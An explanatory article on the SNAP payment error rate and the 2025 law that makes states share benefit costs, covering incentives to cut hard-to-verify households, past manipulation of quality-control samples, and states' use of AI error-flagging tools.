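American states have less freedom to choose their goals for SNAP, the federal food aid programme, than Amsterdam had for Smart Check, because the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) judges them on their payment error rate. This rate measures how accurately a state pays the households that already receive aid. From October 2027, most states with a high rate will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. A state can lower its rate by calculating benefits more carefully, or by demanding so much proof that people with complicated incomes drop out.

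SNAP is an entitlement, like Medicaid, and its stated aim is to relieve hunger. It served 42.4 million people and paid out $95.8 billion in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), according to *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026). A family of four can get up to $994 a month, or less if it has income.

### How the payment error rate works

Every month, each state takes a random sample of households on SNAP and works out what they should have received. USDA's *SNAP Quality Control* explains that reviewers interview the households and check their circumstances against other sources. The states review about 50,000 cases a year between them. USDA re-examines about half of these and uses the results to adjust each state's figure. The rate is

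R = Σᵢ f(Bᵢ) ÷ Σᵢ Bᵢ

where Bᵢ is what household i received and f(Bᵢ) is the difference between that and the correct amount, whether too high or too low. For eligible households, f ignores differences of $58 a month or less (the threshold for fiscal 2026). The table applies the formula to five invented households.

| Household | Correct benefit | Benefit paid | Error counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $300 | $0 |
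| B | $300 | $340 | $0 |
| C | $300 | $200 | $100 |
| D (ineligible) | $0 | $160 | $160 |
| E (wrongly refused) | $300 | $0 | Not in the sample |

The state paid $1,000 and made $260 of countable errors, so its rate is 26%. Household E lost the most, but its loss does not affect the rate.

The formula also treats overpayments slightly more leniently than underpayments because, as Corinth points out, an overpayment increases the total paid, which is the denominator. A state would therefore get its lowest error rate by overpaying every eligible household by exactly $58. Doing this deliberately is illegal, and Congress could remove the incentive by changing the denominator to the benefits households should have received.

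USDA says that payment error rates are not fraud rates and that most errors are unintentional. For example, a caseworker may miscalculate a family's expenses, or the family may forget to report a change in income. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) describes a survey of state agencies in which recipients and administrators seemed to cause about equal shares of the errors. But the Trump administration has described payment errors as fraud, waste and abuse, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026).

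### Wrongful denials fall outside the rate

The U.S. Code defines the payment error rate using a sample of "participating households", so the rate excludes anyone the state has refused or removed. USDA measures those cases separately with the case and procedural error rate, which is the share of denials, terminations and suspensions in which the state made the wrong decision, broke a procedure, acted at the wrong time or sent a faulty notice.

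This rate was 44.5% in fiscal 2023, but many of those errors concerned notices and procedures. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases, according to USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*.

States that do well on one measure can do badly on the other. The next table combines Corinth's list of payment error rates with the figures for denials and removals in USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). Both are for fiscal 2024.

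| State | Payment error rate | Case and procedural error rate |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 3.3% | 7.1% |
| Utah | 5.7% | 67.2% |
| Massachusetts | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Georgia | 15.7% | 82.3% |
| United States | 10.9% | 43.8% |

Under the permanent version of the new cost-sharing rule, a state with Utah's figures would pay none of the cost of benefits, and one with Massachusetts's would pay 15%. Utah's high rate may reflect faulty notices more than wrong decisions, but the rule would not count it in either case.

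Under an older version of the U.S. Code, states with low payment error rates received extra administrative funding only if their rate of invalid denials was also acceptable. The 2025 rule has no similar condition.

### What states will have to pay

Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits. A state could owe a penalty if its error rate was well above the national rate for at least two years in a row, but it could settle by investing half the penalty in fixing the problem. The House Agriculture Committee's *Holding States Accountable* argued that full federal funding gave states little incentive to control costs or improve results for recipients.

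Congress changed the system in *Public Law 119–21* (2025), which also introduced the Medicaid work requirements. The law sets four brackets, starting in fiscal 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. The last column gives the annual cost to a state that issues $1 billion in benefits.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | $50 million |
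| 8% to under 10% | 10% | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $150 million |

Suppose this state has the national error rate for fiscal 2025, which was 10.62%. It makes about $106 million of payment errors a year and owes $150 million. If it reduces its errors by just over $6 million, its rate falls below 10% and it saves $50 million. If it reduces them by another $19 million, its rate falls to about 8.1%, but it saves nothing more. To owe nothing, it has to eliminate just over $46 million of errors in total.

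Because the error rate is estimated from a sample, chance can also move a state across a threshold. If a state's true rate is exactly 10%, its measured rate is about equally likely to fall above or below 10%, and $50 million depends on the result. The association of state human services agencies warns that the rates can fluctuate significantly (APHSA, 2026).

For fiscal 2028, a state can use its payment error rate from either fiscal 2025 or fiscal 2026. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies. States get a temporary delay if their rate is about 13.33% or higher, because the rule applies when the rate multiplied by 1.5 is at least 20%. If two states that each issue $1 billion in benefits had rates of 12.5% and 13.5% in fiscal 2026, the more accurate state would owe $150 million in fiscal 2029 and the other would owe nothing.

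Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) calculates that 35 states would have to pay something in fiscal 2028, based on their fiscal 2025 error rates. Nine other states would avoid paying because their rates were below 6%, and six states and Washington, D.C., would avoid it because their rates were so high.

The same law makes it harder for states to pay for improvements, because in October 2026 it cut the federal share of their administrative costs from 50% to 25%. Brookings also cites a Congressional Budget Office warning that some states could leave SNAP if they had to share its costs, and Alabama has said that it might.

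### Better calculation or fewer complicated households

A hypothetical state pays $300 a month to each of 100 eligible households. Eighty have steady incomes, and the state's countable errors on their payments average $15 per household. The other twenty have irregular earnings, for example from self-employment, and the errors on their payments average $99.

| | Households receiving aid | Benefits paid | Errors | Error rate |
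|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | $30,000 | $3,180 | 10.6% |
| The state halves all its errors | 100 | $30,000 | $1,590 | 5.3% |
| The state demands more proof, and 18 households with irregular earnings drop out | 82 | $24,600 | $1,398 | 5.7% |

Both changes would reduce the state's share of benefits from 15% to zero, but the second would take food aid from 18 eligible households. The separate measure of denials might not reveal this loss, because closing a case may be the correct procedure when a household fails to send a document that the state properly requested.

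The error rate does not reward every cut in enrolment. Corinth shows that adding a household lowers the rate if

f(B) ÷ B < R

Adding a household lowers a state's error rate only if the expected error on that household, as a share of its benefit, is smaller than the state's current rate. Removing such a household raises the rate. In the example, the rate would rise from 10.6% to 11.2% if ten of the households with steady incomes dropped out. Corinth argues that states therefore have a reason to enrol more people whose eligibility is easy to establish, including some very poor people who qualify for large benefits.

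The rule's implied objective is closer to a caseload of people with simple, well-documented finances than to a smaller caseload, because helping fewer people does not always improve a state's error rate. Many hungry people fit that description, but some do not, such as a self-employed driver whose income changes every week.

States will have a more general reason to reduce enrolment once they start paying a share of benefits. At a 15% share, a household that receives $300 a month costs the state $45 a month, however accurately the state calculates its benefit.

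### How accuracy protects recipients

Payment errors harm poor families too. An underpaid household has less money for food, and an overpaid one has to pay the money back. USDA says states must recover overpayments and reimburse underpayments. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach*, argues that improper payments affect low-income households most.

Some states have reduced their error rates by improving how they work. Iowa's rate fell from 6.14% to 5.34% in fiscal 2025, and the state's health and human services department credits clearer policies, staff training and better case reviews (Iowa HHS, 2026). New Jersey's fell from 14.33% to 6.86% in the same year. These figures mostly predate the new law, so rates can fall a long way without its penalties.

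However, Iowa's case and procedural error rate was 45.7% in fiscal 2024, slightly worse than the national figure. A state can pay people on SNAP accurately and still mishandle the cases of those it refuses or removes. CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* similarly argues that an accurate programme still fails if it does not reach the people who need it. South Dakota's low rates on both measures suggest that a state can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

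### What frequent checks did in the past

SNAP households have to recertify, or prove that they still qualify, often every 6 or 12 months. In the 1990s some states required this at least every three months to reduce errors. USDA was concerned that such frequent recertification might also reduce participation, so it commissioned a study of the years 1997 to 2001.

The full report, Abt Associates' *Food Stamp Certification Periods and Payment Accuracy*, notes that more frequent checks could raise or lower the error rate, depending on whether they remove a larger share of the cases with errors or of the accurate ones. Corinth's condition follows the same logic. Several studies, including one by Kabbani and Wilde in 2003, have linked eligibility checks to people leaving the programme sooner.

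A natural experiment in California shows that some people who leave SNAP are still eligible. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) compares people whom the agency assigned to interviews on different dates. Those with later dates had less time to reschedule a missed interview and were over 20% less likely to recertify. Households that failed to recertify because of a later date lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Many soon returned, but a quarter stayed off SNAP for more than a year.

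A family's interview date is unrelated to whether it is poor enough to qualify. Almost all households that dropped out and returned within 90 days had earnings below the SNAP limit when they lost their benefits, according to the American Economic Association. The evidence is weaker for those who stayed away longer, because some may have found better jobs.

Nationally, about one in eight working-age adults in families on SNAP reported in a December 2024 survey that recertification problems had stopped or interrupted their benefits that year (Gupta, Waxman and Karpman, 2025, *Paperwork Burdens Cost One in Eight Working-Age SNAP Recipients Their Benefits*). The survey does not show how many of these families still qualified.

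### When states biased their own samples

A state can also lower its reported error rate by interfering with the measurement. *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy* (Thorn, Baier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Department of Justice settled lawsuits with at least eight state agencies and a consultant over false claims about their SNAP error results. The data were so poor that USDA published fiscal 2015 error rates for only 11 state agencies. The next year, it issued new guidance that covered the proper use of the committees that review errors.

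Such a committee could bias the results even if each correction is honest. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 cases, find errors in 100 and miss errors in another 20. If the committee rechecks only the 100, it may rightly clear 15 of them, but it cannot find the 20 that reviewers missed. The recorded number of errors then falls to 85, when the true number is 105.

USDA's second review and the law both discourage manipulation. The U.S. Code's *§2025. Administrative cost-sharing and quality control* requires USDA to bar anyone who knowingly submits false quality-control information from its contracts and programmes. States that review less than 98% of their required sample must produce a plan to correct the shortfall, which limits how many awkward cases they can leave out. But under the new brackets, states gain far more from a favourable result than before.

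### The fall in enrolment since 2025

The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. AP (2026) attributes the drop to new work rules, stricter eligibility checks and administrative backlogs. In Arizona the number halved. The state had set out to reduce its error rate from 10.80% to below 6%, and had started asking for more documents and checking incomes more often.

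Corinth tested whether states with more to gain from a lower error rate lost more households. States with fiscal 2024 error rates between 6% and 13.33% had the strongest incentive, because a lower rate in 2026 could save them money in both fiscal 2028 and 2029. Enrolment in these states fell by an average of 10.3%, or 9.0% without Arizona, compared with 7.0% in states with lower rates and 7.2% in states with higher rates. These differences were not statistically significant.

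This is evidence that the error rate did not cause most of the national decline. It does not rule out an effect, since the test compares groups of states and would miss any reaction they had in common. In the same survey of state agencies, 74% of the 39 that responded had revised their interviews and added probing questions. Some of those changes will have made benefits more accurate and some may have discouraged eligible people, but the enrolment figures cannot distinguish between these effects.

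### AI tools for finding errors

States are now buying AI systems to find payment errors. The main account of these systems comes from the news organisation Proof News, and Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* summarises its findings. Officials in all three states in the table say caseworkers still make the decisions.

| State | Payment error rate, fiscal 2025 | What the tool does | Reported cost | Reported results |
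|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 9.89% | Looks for errors and inconsistencies before staff approve a case | – | $150,000 of potential errors in 17,500 reviews |
| Nevada | 6.22% | Gives possible errors a risk score, so that staff can check the likeliest first | About $1 million | $130,000 a month of overpayments |
| West Virginia | 6.69% | Same product as Nevada's | Nearly $900,000 | Not fully in use until early 2027 |

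Nevada and West Virginia both have error rates just above the 6% threshold, so a small reduction could save them far more than the software costs. Florida, with a rate of 12.97%, has approved $4 million for machine learning. Seven members of Congress questioned that spending in August and called the technology "relatively unproven".

Michigan's MiCARA tool combines AI with fixed rules to help staff check each case line by line before any money goes out, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A state official called the first three months "a massive improvement". The tool flagged potential errors worth about $8.60 per review. Nationally, SNAP pays about $188 per person a month, so at Michigan's error rate even a one-person case would contain about $19 of errors on average. The tool may therefore be catching less than half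 of the errors, unless new cases contain fewer errors than existing ones.

The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case that has no error. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that the group is concerned about using AI where the state has an incentive to deny benefits. Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in the first two years of using an earlier automated system. A later review of 22,000 of that system's fraud findings concluded that 93% were wrong.

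Nevada says its system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. The published result, from the software company SAS, counts only overpayments, so it does not show whether the tool also finds families who receive too little.

Thorn and colleagues surveyed 44 agencies and found that 15 used a tool to pick out risky cases. These older tools were usually checklists, and only one used machine learning. Earned income and self-employment were among the most common criteria, so working families tended to face more scrutiny. Kansas's checklist flagged only 5% of cases without errors, but it also missed many cases with errors. Rhode Island's tool missed few errors but flagged many accurate cases.

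The harm from a false alarm depends on how the state follows it up. If the state only asks a second caseworker to read the file, the mistake wastes staff time, but if it asks the family for more documents, a family with accurate benefits may lose them.

Thorn and colleagues could measure the effect on payment errors in only one state, Minnesota, which introduced its tool in 2016. They estimated that the tool lowered the error rate by 1.4 percentage points compared with places without one. A simpler test did not show a lasting fall, and by fiscal 2025 Minnesota's rate was 12.58%. A 1.4-point reduction could still save a state near a bracket line tens of millions of dollars.

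Some states could use AI to help caseworkers understand the rules rather than to flag suspicious households. Government Executive (2026) describes a tool that answers policy questions, such as how a change in income affects benefits, and cites its sources. It could prevent wrongful denials as well as payment errors, because caseworkers can consult it before they approve or deny benefits. By contrast, a tool that checks only cases about to receive money will not find families the state has already refused.
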